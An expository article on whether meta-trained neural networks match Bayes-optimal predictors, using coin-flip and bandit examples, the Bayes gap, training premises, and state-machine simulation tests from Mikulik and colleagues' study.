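# Do trained neural networks implement the optimal algorithm for their task, and how can it be checked without a closed-form solution?

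## What it means for a trained network to be optimal

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes numbers as input (an encoded sentence, the record of some coin flips), combines them through many layers of simple arithmetic, and outputs numbers, often a probability for each thing that could come next. Training starts with random weights, measures how badly the outputs fit some examples, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that improves the fit, and repeats this many thousands of times. The measure of how badly the outputs fit is called the training loss. For networks that output probabilities, it is usually log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the actual outcome. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. It is one bit if the outcome was assigned probability 1/2, three bits if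 1/8, and infinite if zero.

Two designs matter for sequences. A recurrent network reads one item at a time and updates a memory state, which is a list of numbers, after each item. A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, can access all the earlier items directly and forms each prediction from a weighted average over them, using weights it computes from the items themselves.

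Meta-learning trains a network on many related tasks, rather than one, so that it can adapt to a new task with its weights fixed. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) describes the training loop in four steps: reset the network's memory, draw a task at random, generate data from that task, and adjust the weights to reduce the loss on those data. The network never receives the identity of the task, so it can lower its loss only by using what it has observed so far. Researchers call it in-context learning when a sequence model adapts in this way to examples in its input, as when a language model picks up a new labelling scheme from a few examples in a prompt.

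The task distribution, the rule by which training draws its tasks, determines the best possible adaptation. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, argued that ideal training produces exactly this adaptation. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) restates the result for transformers with unlimited training data and enough capacity.

### One coin, three flips

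Suppose a mint produces coins whose probability of heads, $\theta$, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For each sequence, someone takes a new coin and flips it repeatedly, and a network has to give the probability of heads on the next flip. Each coin is a separate task. Genewein and colleagues trained a transformer and a recurrent network on this problem, with 100 flips per coin.

For a Bayesian reasoner the task distribution plays the part of the prior, the probabilities of the possible tasks before any observation. Observations $x$ turn the prior $P(\theta)$ into the posterior by Bayes' rule:

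$$P(\theta \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)}{\int P(x \mid \theta')\,P(\theta')\,d\theta'}.$$

After heads, heads, tails the likelihood $P(x \mid \theta)$ is $\theta^2(1-\theta)$, and the posterior density comes to $12\,\theta^2(1-\theta)$. The forecast for the next flip then averages the forecasts of all the possible coins, each weighted by its posterior probability. This average is the posterior predictive:

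$$P(\text{heads} \mid x) = \int \theta \, P(\theta \mid x)\, d\theta = \frac{3}{5}.$$

For $h$ heads in $n$ flips, the same integral gives $(h+1)/(n+2)$, known as Laplace's rule. This is the frequency of heads after adding one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the record.

A network that simply reports the observed frequency outputs 2/3 instead. What does that cost? The Kullback–Leibler divergence gives the answer. It is the expected extra log loss from forecasting with probabilities $q$ when the right ones are $p$:

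$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

With $p = (3/5, 2/5)$ and $q = (2/3, 1/3)$ it comes to about 0.014 bits.

Two yardsticks are in play here and they are easy to confuse. Someone who knew the bias of the coin would still lose about 0.842 bits on the fourth flip, averaged over the coins that could have produced heads, heads, tails, because flips are random. The forecast 3/5 loses 0.971 bits and the forecast 2/3 loses 0.985. Regret is the distance to the person who knows the task at hand: 0.129 bits for 3/5 and 0.143 for 2/3. No forecaster who has only the three flips to go on can expect a regret below 0.129. A predictor is Bayes-optimal if its expected loss is the lowest that anyone can reach who knows the task distribution but not the task, and the Bayes gap is a trained network's expected loss minus that lowest value. Under log loss,

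$$\text{Bayes gap} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D(Q_{\text{Bayes}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,Q_{\text{network}}(\cdot \mid x))\big] \ge 0,$$

where $Q$ stands for each predictor's probabilities for the next observation and the average runs over histories $x$ drawn from the task distribution. The gap vanishes only if the two predictors agree on every history that can occur.

The term "Bayes gap" comes from *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2025), which splits a network's expected squared error into the Bayes gap and the posterior variance. In the coin example, estimating the bias as 2/3 after the three flips gives an expected squared error of 0.0444. Of that, 0.0400 is the posterior variance, which training cannot remove, and 0.0044 is the Bayes gap.

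The 0.014 bits are the frequency rule's extra loss on one prediction after one history, and they understate how badly the rule does overall. After a single head, the rule gives heads a probability of 1. The next flip is tails one time in three, and the loss is then infinite. The same happens within the sequence heads, heads, tails, where the rule gives the final tails a probability of 0. So a small gap after one history can go with a large average gap over whole sequences, or the reverse.

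### Optimal relative to what

In *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) recall the well-known result that no learning algorithm beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. A network can therefore be optimal only for a specified task distribution, loss, horizon, and limit on the information and computation the predictor may use. Changing any of these can change what is optimal, even for predicting flips of the same coin.

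The optimal forecast depends on the task distribution. Suppose the mint produces only two kinds of coin, with biases 0.2 and 0.8, in equal numbers. After heads, heads, tails, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of the 0.8 coin, and the optimal forecast is 0.68. The forecast 3/5, which was optimal for the uniform mint, now loses 0.020 bits, while the naive 2/3 loses less than 0.001. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained one small transformer on each mint and then tested both on a coin with a bias of 0.4, which the two-coin mint never makes. After 256 flips, the transformer from the uniform mint had a regret of 0.003 bits on the next flip, the same as the exact Bayesian predictor for that mint. The transformer from the two-coin mint had a regret of 0.130 bits. The Bayesian predictor for that mint did even worse, at 0.151, because it assigns probability only to 0.2 and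 0.8 and ends up putting nearly all of it on 0.2. A network that departs from the Bayes-optimal predictor can do better on a particular coin because that predictor is optimal only on average over its own task distribution.

The choice of loss, as Ortega and colleagues put it, "specifies what solving the task means". The best answer is 3/5 under both log loss on the next flip and squared error on the bias, because the posterior mean minimises both. Under absolute error on the bias, the best answer is the posterior median, about 0.614. If only a near-exact hit on the bias counts, the best answer is the peak of the posterior, 2/3, which makes the frequency rule optimal. If the network only has to call heads or tails, every forecast above one half leads to the same call, so they all have a Bayes gap of zero. Someone who grades a network by a different loss from the one it was trained on can therefore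 report false faults or miss real ones.

The horizon, meaning the number of steps that count, makes no difference to a pure forecaster. The coin falls as it falls, and each forecast can be optimal by itself. It matters as soon as the choices affect what there is to see. Suppose that in each round an agent may either flip the coin and earn 1 for heads, or decline the flip and take a sure 0.62. After heads, heads, tails a flip is worth 0.60 on average, so with one round left the agent should take the sure payment. With two rounds left it should flip:

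- Taking the sure payment twice earns 1.240.
- Flipping first earns 0.60 on average in that round. If the flip shows heads (probability 3/5), the estimate rises to 2/3 and a second flip is the better choice. If it shows tails, the estimate falls to 1/2 and the agent takes 0.62. The total is 0.60 + 0.40 + 0.248 = 1.248.

The first flip loses a little money but gives information, which is useful only if there is a later round to use it in. Problems where an agent repeatedly picks among options with unknown payoffs are called bandits. Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019) explain in *VariBAD* that a Bayes-optimal agent explores only as far as exploring raises its expected reward within the horizon. An agent that never explores may therefore be badly trained, or it may have been trained on episodes too short for exploring to help.

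Information is the simplest of these to vary. If the predictor is given only the numbers of heads and tails, without their order, the optimal forecast stays at 3/5, because the two counts are a sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps everything needed for an optimal prediction. If it is given only the last flip, a tail, the optimal forecast drops to 1/3. If it is given the coin's bias, the optimal forecast is the bias itself.

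A limit on memory works much like a limit on information, except that the predictor can select what to discard. Laplace's rule needs counts that grow without bound. *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz, 2023) surveys what an algorithm can do with only $S$ memory states, a fixed rule for moving between them and a fixed answer for each. A machine with one state always gives the same answer, and for the uniform mint the best such answer is 1/2. More states help, but slowly. *Deterministic Finite-Memory Bias Estimation* (Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz, 2022) completes a proof that the long-run squared error of the best deterministic machine, judged on its worst coin, is of order $1/S$, whereas with an unlimited counter the error falls to zero. Small changes in the rules can also matter a great deal. According to the survey, a machine needs only three states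 to tell which of two known coins is being flipped, with arbitrarily small error, if it also has a clock that doesn't count towards its memory and its rules can change with the number of the flip.

Limits on computing time can open a much wider gap. Suppose the coin is replaced by a program that stretches a short secret key into a long sequence of heads and tails, and the task distribution is uniform over keys. The Bayes-optimal predictor checks every key against the flips so far, and once only one key fits, it predicts each later flip with certainty. As Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, cryptographers conjecture that some programs of this kind are strong enough that no observer without the key can distinguish their output from fair coin flips in computing time that grows only polynomially with the key's length. If the conjecture holds, the best forecast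 for an observer with that limit stays at 1/2 when the flips come from such a program.

The usual definition of Bayes-optimal, which the Bayes gap relies on, sets no limit on memory or time, so a network with a positive gap may still be the best network of its size. Binz and colleagues consider this useful for psychology, because researchers can deliberately shrink a network to study what the best learner with limited resources would do. They cite a study in which a network with a single hidden unit reproduced human errors such as neglecting base rates.

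### Why the optimum rarely has a formula

Laplace's rule is a closed-form solution, a formula that can be evaluated directly. It exists because the uniform distribution happens to belong to the beta family. Updating a beta prior on coin flips always gives another beta distribution, so each update just adds to one of two counters. Statisticians call such a prior conjugate. Binz and colleagues give another example, the lengths of insects of an unknown species. If the lengths within a species and the average lengths across species both follow normal distributions, the posterior is normal too.

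Changing the prior usually breaks the match. For example, if a coin's log-odds of heads follow a normal distribution, there is in general no formula for the optimal forecast. An exponential prior on the average length still gives a posterior that standard functions describe, a normal distribution cut off at zero, so Binz and colleagues are wrong to say that this prior rules out an analytical posterior.

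With one unknown number, a computer can evaluate the integral on a fine grid. But the work grows exponentially with the number of unknowns, so a grid with 100 points for each of ten unknowns has $10^{20}$ points. Discrete unknowns can be just as difficult. One of Feder and Urbanke's sources emits 16 symbols, each standing for a pair of hidden coordinates, with a secret table of pairs drawn afresh for every sequence. The exact Bayesian forecast has to average over 259,459,200 essentially different tables, and they carried out that sum. For two coordinates with eight values each, their counting formula gives about $4 \times 10^{79}$ tables, which is too many to sum over.

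Agents face a second obstacle because their best action depends on both their belief state, which is the posterior over tasks after everything seen so far, and how each action would change it. Small bandits can be solved exactly by working backwards from the last round, as in the example with the sure payment. With two unknown coins and 100 rounds, a complete table of belief states has about 4.6 million entries, which is small enough to compute. With ten coins, it has about $3 \times 10^{22}$. According to Zintgraf and colleagues, in realistic tasks the form of the true model is typically unknown, the posterior is often intractable, and planning over beliefs typically remains intractable even when the posterior is available. They say exact solutions are out of reach "for all but the smallest tasks".

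Meta-learning avoids all of this because it needs only samples from the task distribution, not the formula. This makes a meta-trained network most appealing for tasks where no one can write down the answer it should give, but without that answer, its results are hard to check.

### Behaviour and computation

So far we have judged optimality by outputs, but two networks can produce the same outputs by different computations. Suppose both match Laplace's rule on every sequence of up to ten flips, so that each answers 3/5 after heads, heads, tails. One keeps a count of heads and a count of tails, which takes only 66 memory states. The other has in effect memorised a separate answer for each of the 2,047 possible histories, including the empty one. Both have a Bayes gap of zero on these sequences, so comparing their outputs there cannot distinguish them. After an eleventh flip, the first can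 continue counting, while the second has no stored answer. Feder and Urbanke, whose transformers come close to the Bayesian reference on many sources, make the same distinction about their own results: "Agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation."

A trained network can be optimal in two senses. Its behaviour can be optimal for a stated task distribution, loss, horizon and budget. The computation that produces this behaviour can also be optimal, meaning that the network's internal states track the same information as the states of the Bayesian solution and change as those states change.

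## Why training should produce the Bayes-optimal predictor, premise by premise

Ortega and colleagues explain why a meta-trained network should end up behaving as if it applied Bayes' rule, even though nobody programs the rule into it. The statistics of the training data already contain the rule. In a million training sequences from the uniform mint, each from a new coin, about 83,000 begin with heads, heads, tails, and in about 50,000 of those the next flip is heads. A network that must give one probability after heads, heads, tails, without knowing which coin produced the sequence, gets the lowest loss by matching that fraction, which is 3/5. Coins that favour heads start this way more often than coins that favour tails, so grouping the sequences by how they begin weights the coins as Bayes' rule would, without anyone computing a posterior.

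The general argument is short. Let $P(x \mid \theta)$ be the probability that task $\theta$ produces the sequence $x$, and let $Q(x)$ be the probability the network gives to $x$, which is the product of its successive forecasts. The expected log loss averages over tasks and then over sequences. Since $Q$ does not depend on $\theta$, one can average over the tasks first, which leaves only the mixture $P(x) = \sum_\theta P(\theta)P(x \mid \theta)$:

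$$\sum_\theta P(\theta) \sum_x P(x \mid \theta)\,[-\log_2 Q(x)] = -\sum_x P(x)\log_2 Q(x) = \underbrace{-\sum_x P(x)\log_2 P(x)}_{\text{entropy of the mixture}} + D(P \,\|\, Q).$$

The entropy depends only on the task distribution, so no predictor can reduce it. The divergence is never negative, and it vanishes only if $Q = P$. A predictor that matches the mixture on whole sequences also matches its conditional probabilities, and the mixture's probability for the next observation given the past is exactly the posterior predictive. So the Bayes-optimal predictor minimises the expected log loss, and it is the only one that does. The divergence also splits into one Bayes gap per step:

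$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}}\big[D(P(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\,\|\,Q(\cdot \mid x_{<t}))\big].$$

Binz and colleagues trace the result for a single prediction back to a theorem that Aitchison proved in 1975. The mathematics is not in dispute, but all it describes is the location of a minimum. To get from there to an actual trained network takes four more premises:

1. The network can represent the Bayes-optimal predictor.
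2. Optimisation finds it.
3. Training samples enough tasks for the average over the samples to stand in for the expected loss.
4. In use, the tasks come from the same distribution as in training.

Ortega and colleagues call it "a very strong assumption" that training reaches the minimiser, and they expect the trained network to match the Bayes-optimal predictor only on the most probable sequences.

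### Can the network represent the optimum?

Binz and colleagues are not very worried about this premise, because a sufficiently wide neural network can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. But the required width can be enormous. In *In-Context Learning as Nonparametric Conditional Probability Estimation*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2025) prove that a transformer can approximate any smooth rule for reading class probabilities off a prompt, but the number of parallel attention units in their construction grows exponentially with the length of the prompt. For ten labelled examples with five features each, two classes and a target error of 0.1, the construction can need roughly $10^{77}$ units, ignoring constants.

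That number is enough for any smooth rule, however irregular, and Bayes-optimal predictors are usually far more regular. The coin predictor, for instance, needs only its two counts. Whenever the examples are exchangeable (their order carries no information), a network can encode each one separately, average the codes, and predict from the average alone, which does not grow in size with the prompt. Feder and Urbanke describe a similar process in ordinary transformers, where attention can select and add up the relevant statistics and the layers in between can learn to turn them into a forecast. Ortega and colleagues note that without any such regularity, the number of distinct cases the network has to learn grows exponentially with the length of the sequence.

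Too little depth limits a network more strictly than too little width. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives a lower bound on the error when a fixed share of the input distribution needs more successive steps of computation than the network's layers can supply. The bound is proportional to that share, less a small tolerance, and holds however wide the network is. It disappears once the network has enough layers for every input that can occur. This problem does not arise in counting coin flips. Where it does arise, training can at best find the best predictor the network can represent, and more data will not close the remaining Bayes gap.

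### Does optimisation find it?

The premise that gradient descent finds the best weights has the least theory behind it. Log loss is convex in the forecasts but not in the weights, so gradient descent can settle where no small change to the weights helps, even though very different weights would do better. Binz and colleagues know of no theorem that rules this out. The existing bounds mostly avoid the question. Liu and colleagues treat the gap between the achieved training loss and the best reachable one as a fixed unknown throughout their proof, and Wakayama and Suzuki assume that it is zero.

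The defence is empirical. Binz and colleagues rely on the finding that trained networks have often come very close to the optimum on tasks where researchers know it. This is reasonable, but the evidence comes only from tasks where someone could check. On other tasks, a training loss that has stopped falling is weak evidence that the network is optimal. The loss is the entropy plus the network's gap from the optimum, so without knowing the entropy, one cannot tell whether a plateau at 0.75 bits is all unavoidable noise or partly a failure to learn.

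### How many tasks are enough?

A real training run minimises the average loss over a finite sample, and if the sample contains few tasks, the minimiser may suit only those (a later section looks at this case). Wakayama and Suzuki give an explicit bound for regression. In their model, someone first draws a family of tasks, such as linear functions, then a function from that family, and then a prompt of $p$ example inputs with noisy outputs. The training set consists of $N$ such prompts. Their network is a simplified transformer that pays equal attention to every example. It encodes each one as $m$ numbers, averages the codes, and feeds the average and the new input to a second network, which makes the prediction. Under squared error, the expected Bayes gap is at most of order

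$$m^{-2\alpha/d} + \frac{m}{pN} + \frac{1}{N},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here $d$ is the number of input features plus one, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how smoothly the Bayes-optimal prediction changes with the examples.

A larger $m$ lowers the first term by allowing a finer approximation, but raises the second because the finer approximation takes more data to estimate. With the best choice of $m$, their sum is of order $(pN)^{-2\alpha/(d+2\alpha)}$. With five input features and $\alpha = 1$, the exponent is $-1/4$, so halving this sum takes sixteen times as much data. The last term, $1/N$, does not depend on the context length. All the examples in a prompt come from one task, so long prompts cannot fully replace many prompts.

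The theorem assumes bounded inputs and functions, a smooth Bayes-optimal predictor, and weights that exactly minimise the training loss. It also assumes equal attention weights. An ordinary transformer computes its attention weights from the prompt, which makes the class of functions it can represent much harder to analyse. Wakayama and Suzuki leave that case open.

Wakayama and Suzuki nevertheless used an ordinary transformer in their experiments, a 12-layer version of OpenAI's GPT-2 design. The tasks were a mixture of linear functions and functions linear in the hyperbolic tangent of the inputs, chosen so that the Bayes-optimal prediction has a closed form. They varied $N$ from 128 to 8,192 and $p$ from 1 to 15, and the Bayes gap generally fell as either increased. A formula of the same form as the theorem's explained 91% of the variation in the gap, while formulas in $N$ alone or $p$ alone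 explained 3% and 2%. But the pooled runs varied both numbers, so a formula that ignored one of them was bound to do badly, and some other formula using both might have fitted just as well. Wakayama and Suzuki claim support only for the general trend. The theorem also assumes bounded inputs, whereas the experiments used normally distributed ones, which are unbounded. The experiments therefore show that the pattern extends beyond the theorem's assumptions more than they test the theorem itself.

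With 12.8 million prompts, the gap fell below 0.01. The gap was larger on a harder mixture of three families. At the lowest noise level, the transformer's mean squared error after five examples was 0.156, compared with 0.109 for the Bayes-optimal predictor. The transformer's error was 43% higher, but the difference was small compared with the errors of about 18 or 19 that both made after a single example.

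Results for other problems have much the same form. For classification, Liu and colleagues bound the excess loss by an approximation error, an optimisation gap and a term that shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training tasks. Each term corresponds to one of the first three premises. *Learning to Infer* (2026) studies networks that learn to choose between statistical models. It bounds the expected divergence from the models' posterior probabilities to the network's estimates, and the optimisation error is again an added term in the bound.

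With finite training data, expected log loss can be infinite, because a network may assign probability zero to an event that is absent from its training data but can still occur. Liu and colleagues cap the loss for this reason. Li and Teng (2026) show in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* that the expected divergence can be infinite for every finite training set, while the part of the expected squared error due to finite data falls exponentially with the number of training sequences.

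### What a small Bayes gap leaves open

Suppose training has gone well and the Bayes gap is tiny. The network can still be badly wrong in places, because the gap weights each history by how often it occurs. Take histories that occur once in 10,000 sequences and after which the next observation is certain. A network that answers 1/2 there loses one full bit more than necessary, as much as if it had learned nothing from the history. Its average loss on that prediction rises by

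$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 1 \text{ bit} = 0.0001 \text{ bits},$$

which nobody would notice on a loss curve. The gap does limit how common such errors are. If it is 0.0001 bits, histories with an excess loss of one bit or more cannot have a total probability above one in 10,000. It says very little about how large the errors are on the histories within that fraction.

Li and Teng show that, on a task with prior probability $w$, the exact Bayesian predictor loses at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits more in total than a predictor that knows the task, however long the sequence. For a one-in-10,000 task, that is 13.3 bits. A network that is only nearly Bayesian lacks this guarantee. Suppose the task produces a fixed sequence whose opening almost never occurs under any other task, and the network copies the Bayesian predictor everywhere except on the 100 predictions after that opening, where it always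 answers 1/2. Its total Bayes gap is at most $100 \times 0.0001 = 0.01$ bits, yet it loses 100 bits on those predictions whenever the task comes up. In general, a total gap of $\eta$ bits allows an extra error of order $\eta/w$ on a single task, although the extra error averaged over the task distribution is only of order $\eta$. Li and Teng constructed this worst case by hand. The proof gives no reason to think that training tends to produce such networks, and a network that generalises well from common histories to rare ones may not have this problem.

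The same reasoning applies to the premise that the network meets the same distribution in use as in training. If no task becomes more than $C$ times as probable as it was in training, Li and Teng bound the average extra error by a term of order $\log C + C\eta$. The $\log C$ term accounts for starting from the wrong prior, which can add error even for the exact Bayesian predictor, and $C\eta$ is the original gap multiplied by $C$. They therefore recommend giving rare but important tasks a larger share of the training data. For changes in the inputs alone, Wakayama and Suzuki show that the Bayes gap changes at most in proportion to the distance between the old and new input distributions. Moderate shifts therefore add only moderate error, at least if the gap was small to begin with. But if a task had probability zero in training, no finite $C$ exists and Li and Teng's bound gives no guarantee.

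Training does not constrain a network's forecasts after histories that never occur in training, because those histories carry no weight in the loss. For some of them, no correct forecast exists. If a mint produces only two-headed and two-tailed coins, a head followed by a tail is impossible, and Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero. Other histories have a correct forecast, but the loss does not cover them. A network trained on sequences of 100 flips never has to forecast after 150, although Laplace's rule still applies there. Ortega and colleagues leave such cases to the network's ability to generalise. In practice, most histories within the trained length are unseen too, since 100 flips can come out in about $10^{30}$ ways.

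### When the network acts

The derivation assumed a fixed distribution of histories. An agent's choices, unlike a forecaster's, determine which histories it sees, so the distribution depends on the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), which changes during training. The right training data would come from the optimal policy, but finding that policy is the goal of training. Ortega and colleagues describe two ways around this problem.

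If an expert policy is available for every training task, the network can learn to predict the expert's actions. The network's own actions produce the histories, and log loss compares its choices with those of an expert who knows the task. Most of the derivation for forecasters then applies again, but a network that predicts the expert as well as possible does Thompson sampling instead of acting Bayes-optimally. At each step, it acts as if a task drawn at random from the posterior were the true one. In the earlier game with the sure payment of 0.62, an expert who knows the bias flips whenever it exceeds 0.62. After heads, heads, tails, the posterior probability that it does is 0.49, so the network flips 49% of the time, whether there are one or two rounds left. The Bayes-optimal agent never flips with one round left and always flips with two.

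The other way is to learn from reward, starting with nearly random actions and gradually favouring those that seem to bring more of it. This signal is much less informative. After a coin flip, one can work out what every possible forecast would have lost, but a reward gives information only about the action the agent took. Reward is also noisy. In the game, with one round left, the two actions differ by 0.02 in expected reward, while a flip yields either 0 or 1, so it takes about 2,400 flips after this one history to reduce the standard error of the average reward to 0.01. An agent that stops flipping too early also stops collecting the evidence that could correct it, which is one cause of the exploration failures discussed later.

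There may also be more than one optimal policy. With a sure payment of 0.60 and one round left, flipping and declining are worth the same, so an optimal agent may do either or choose at random. Two optimal agents can therefore act differently at many points. Under log loss, the optimal forecast is unique after any history that can occur.

### From behaviour to sufficient statistics

Beyond these claims about outputs, Ortega and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the trained network's memory state acts as a sufficient statistic of the past and changes with each observation as that statistic should. The argument for recurrent networks is simple. The network's forecasts depend on the past only through its memory state, so two histories that lead to the same state get the same forecasts for any continuation. If those forecasts are Bayes-optimal for every continuation, the state must differ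 between any two histories that call for different forecasts at some point. To illustrate the claim, Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network with 20 memory cells on sequences of ten coin flips and projected its states onto two dimensions. The projection closely resembles the grid of head and tail counts that the theory predicts, but it shows only one small network, and they judged the resemblance by eye.

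The argument also doesn't show that the network must keep only the two counts, because a complete record of the flips is a sufficient statistic too. Ortega and colleagues point out that training does not enforce the smallest possible memory, and that different random initializations can lead to different state machines. The argument shows even less about a transformer, because the earlier observations stay available at every step and no single internal state has to carry them all forward.

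It matters, too, that the argument starts from exactly optimal forecasts. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) sets out a decomposition, which it credits to Silva and colleagues, that shows what happens when they are only nearly optimal. If a network predicts from an internal summary $S$ of the history $x$, then

$$\text{Bayes gap} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D(P(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid S))\big]}_{\text{information missing from the summary}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D(P(\cdot \mid S)\,\|\,Q(\cdot \mid S))\big]}_{\text{poor use of the summary}}.$$

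A network that stores only the last of three flips from the uniform mint, and makes the best possible forecast from it, has a Bayes gap of 0.072 bits, all due to missing information. Another network could store the counts of heads and tails, which are a sufficient statistic, and have the same gap because it turns them into slightly wrong forecasts. Only a gap of exactly zero rules out both missing information and wrong forecasts, and only for the next observation. To tell the two networks apart, one has to examine their internal states, as Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues did in 2020 on 14 tasks.

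## Acting like the optimal algorithm and implementing it

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested both claims of Ortega and colleagues: that meta-trained networks act Bayes-optimally, and that their memory works like the memory of the Bayesian solution. Testing the second claim requires a definition of what it means for two systems to compute in the same way, and the paper took one from theoretical computer science.

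### State machines and simulation

A state machine has a set of states, a starting state and two fixed rules. At each step it reads an input $x_t$, gives an output and moves to a new state:

$$y_t = f(x_t, s_{t-1}), \qquad s_t = g(x_t, s_{t-1}).$$

A recurrent network with fixed weights is a state machine whose states are lists of numbers. The Bayes-optimal predictor for the uniform mint is also a state machine, and its state is the pair of counts (heads, tails). If it is in state (2, 0) and reads a tail, it moves to (2, 1) and assigns probability 3/5 to heads on the next flip.

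Machine $M$ simulates machine $N$ if some function $\phi$ assigns a state of $M$ to every state of $N$, sends the starting state to the starting state, and satisfies

$$\phi(g_N(x,s)) = g_M(x,\phi(s)), \qquad f_N(x,s) = f_M(x,\phi(s))$$

for every input $x$ and every state $s$ that $N$ can reach. By the first condition, translating a state and then taking a step leads to the same place as taking the step and then translating. By the second, the outputs agree. If each machine simulates the other, then translating there and back returns every reachable state to itself, so the machines are identical except for the names of their states. This is why Mikulik and colleagues treat simulation in both directions as computational equivalence. It leaves open how a machine carries out a single step, since one might add 1 to a counter where another looks up the new count in a table.

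Equal outputs are a weaker requirement than simulation. The two machines from the first section both follow Laplace's rule for up to ten flips, one with 66 pairs of counts and the other with 2,047 memorised histories. The counting machine simulates the memorising machine, because each history determines one pair of counts. The memorising machine does not simulate the counting machine. After heads-tails-heads and after tails-heads-heads, the counting machine is in the same state, (2, 1), but the memorising machine is in two different states, and a function cannot map one state to two.

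The counting machine had to succeed, because the Bayes-optimal machine simulates every exactly optimal predictor, however that predictor works internally. By the argument at the end of the previous section, a network with exactly optimal forecasts is in different states after histories with different counts. Each of its states therefore determines the counts, which is enough to define $\phi$. Success in this direction shows nothing beyond equal outputs. Testing whether the network simulates the optimal machine is informative, because it can do so only if it merges every pair of histories that the optimal machine merges. (Computer scientists often define simulation by a relation that may pair one state with several. For deterministic machines like these, that looser definition is equivalent to equal outputs.) Real networks are only nearly optimal, so both directions are worth measuring, but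 the second is more informative.

### Fourteen tasks with known solutions

Mikulik and colleagues used ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks, all with episodes of 20 steps. The prediction tasks covered three kinds of coin, three kinds of three-sided die, two exponential distributions with an unknown rate and two normal distributions with an unknown mean. All ten have conjugate priors, so a few running totals are enough to compute the optimal forecast. In the bandit tasks, at each step the agent chose between two options, called arms. The arms paid 0 or 1 in two tasks and normally distributed amounts in the other two.

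The networks were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which are recurrent networks with learned gates that control what the memory keeps. The memory state had 64 numbers for prediction and 512 for the bandits. Mikulik and colleagues trained ten networks per task from different random weights and tested each on 500 episodes. For prediction, they compared the network's behaviour with the optimum by summing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimal forecasts and the network's over the episode. This doesn't work for bandits, where different actions can be equally good, so they used the absolute difference in average reward instead.

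The table gives medians over the ten runs for seven of the tasks, before and after training. The first column of numbers compares behaviour, and the other two give the output distances from the simulation test, explained below.

| Task | Behaviour | Network mapped to optimal machine | Optimal machine mapped to network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin, uniform bias | 3.178 → 0.006 | 0.162 → 0.0006 | 0.152 → 0.030 |
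| Coin, mostly tails | 6.079 → 0.001 | 0.419 → 0.0002 | 0.289 → 0.156 |
| Die, uniform | 3.755 → 0.005 | 0.194 → 0.001 | 0.176 → 0.010 |
| Normal, mean near 0 | 9.849 → 0.014 | 0.375 → 0.010 | 0.461 → 0.111 |
| Exponential, wide prior | 155 → 0.066 | 120,000 → 0.842 | 10.8 → 0.412 |
| Bandit, two uniform coins | 0.109 → 0.005 | 0.114 → 0.002 | 0.045 → 0.104 |
| Bandit, normal, wide prior | 0.415 → 0.010 | 0.419 → 0.011 | 0.438 → 0.430 |

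The trained networks' behaviour closely matches the optimal algorithm's. On the uniform coin, they lost less than 0.01 bits in total over all 20 forecasts, while the frequency rule loses 0.014 bits on the single forecast after heads, heads, tails. Of the ten prediction tasks, the wide exponential had the largest loss, at 0.066. The runs differed early in training but ended close to each other and to the optimum. In the bandit with two uniform coins, the untrained networks differed from the reference player by 0.109 per pull and the trained ones by 0.005.

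### Was the bandit reference optimal?

The reference player in the bandits used Gittins indices. An arm's index is the sure payment per round that would leave a player indifferent between taking it and starting on the arm. *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits* (Edwards, 2019) shows how to compute the index by solving that choice for a series of trial payments, narrowing the interval that contains the index each time. Always playing the arm with the highest index is optimal if the game never ends and each round counts for a fixed fraction of the one before. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) points out that the optimality proof needs both conditions.

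The episodes had 20 steps. In their appendix, Mikulik and colleagues give the correct recursion, in which nothing after the last step has any value, but they call the direct calculation intractable and use Gittins indices with a discount factor of 0.95 instead. (They cite an unrelated paper by a different Edwards for the method, and probably mean the one above.) At that discount, steps after the twentieth carry 36% of the total weight in the infinite game. A player following Gittins indices therefore keeps exploring for the sake of later steps that the episodes don't include.

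For example, in the earlier game with a sure payment of 0.62, an agent that has seen heads, heads, tails and has one round left should take the payment. But at a discount of 0.95, the coin's Gittins index is above 0.66, because a player does better than a steady payment of 0.66 by flipping once, then flipping forever after heads or switching to that payment after tails. A player who follows the index therefore flips even in the last round.

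The substitution was also unnecessary for the two bandits that pay 0 or 1. Two arms and 20 pulls give only 10,626 combinations of successes and failures, few enough to compute the optimum exactly by working backwards from the last pull. In *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation*, Kaufmann (2016) computed the exact Bayesian optimum of such a bandit for up to 70 pulls.

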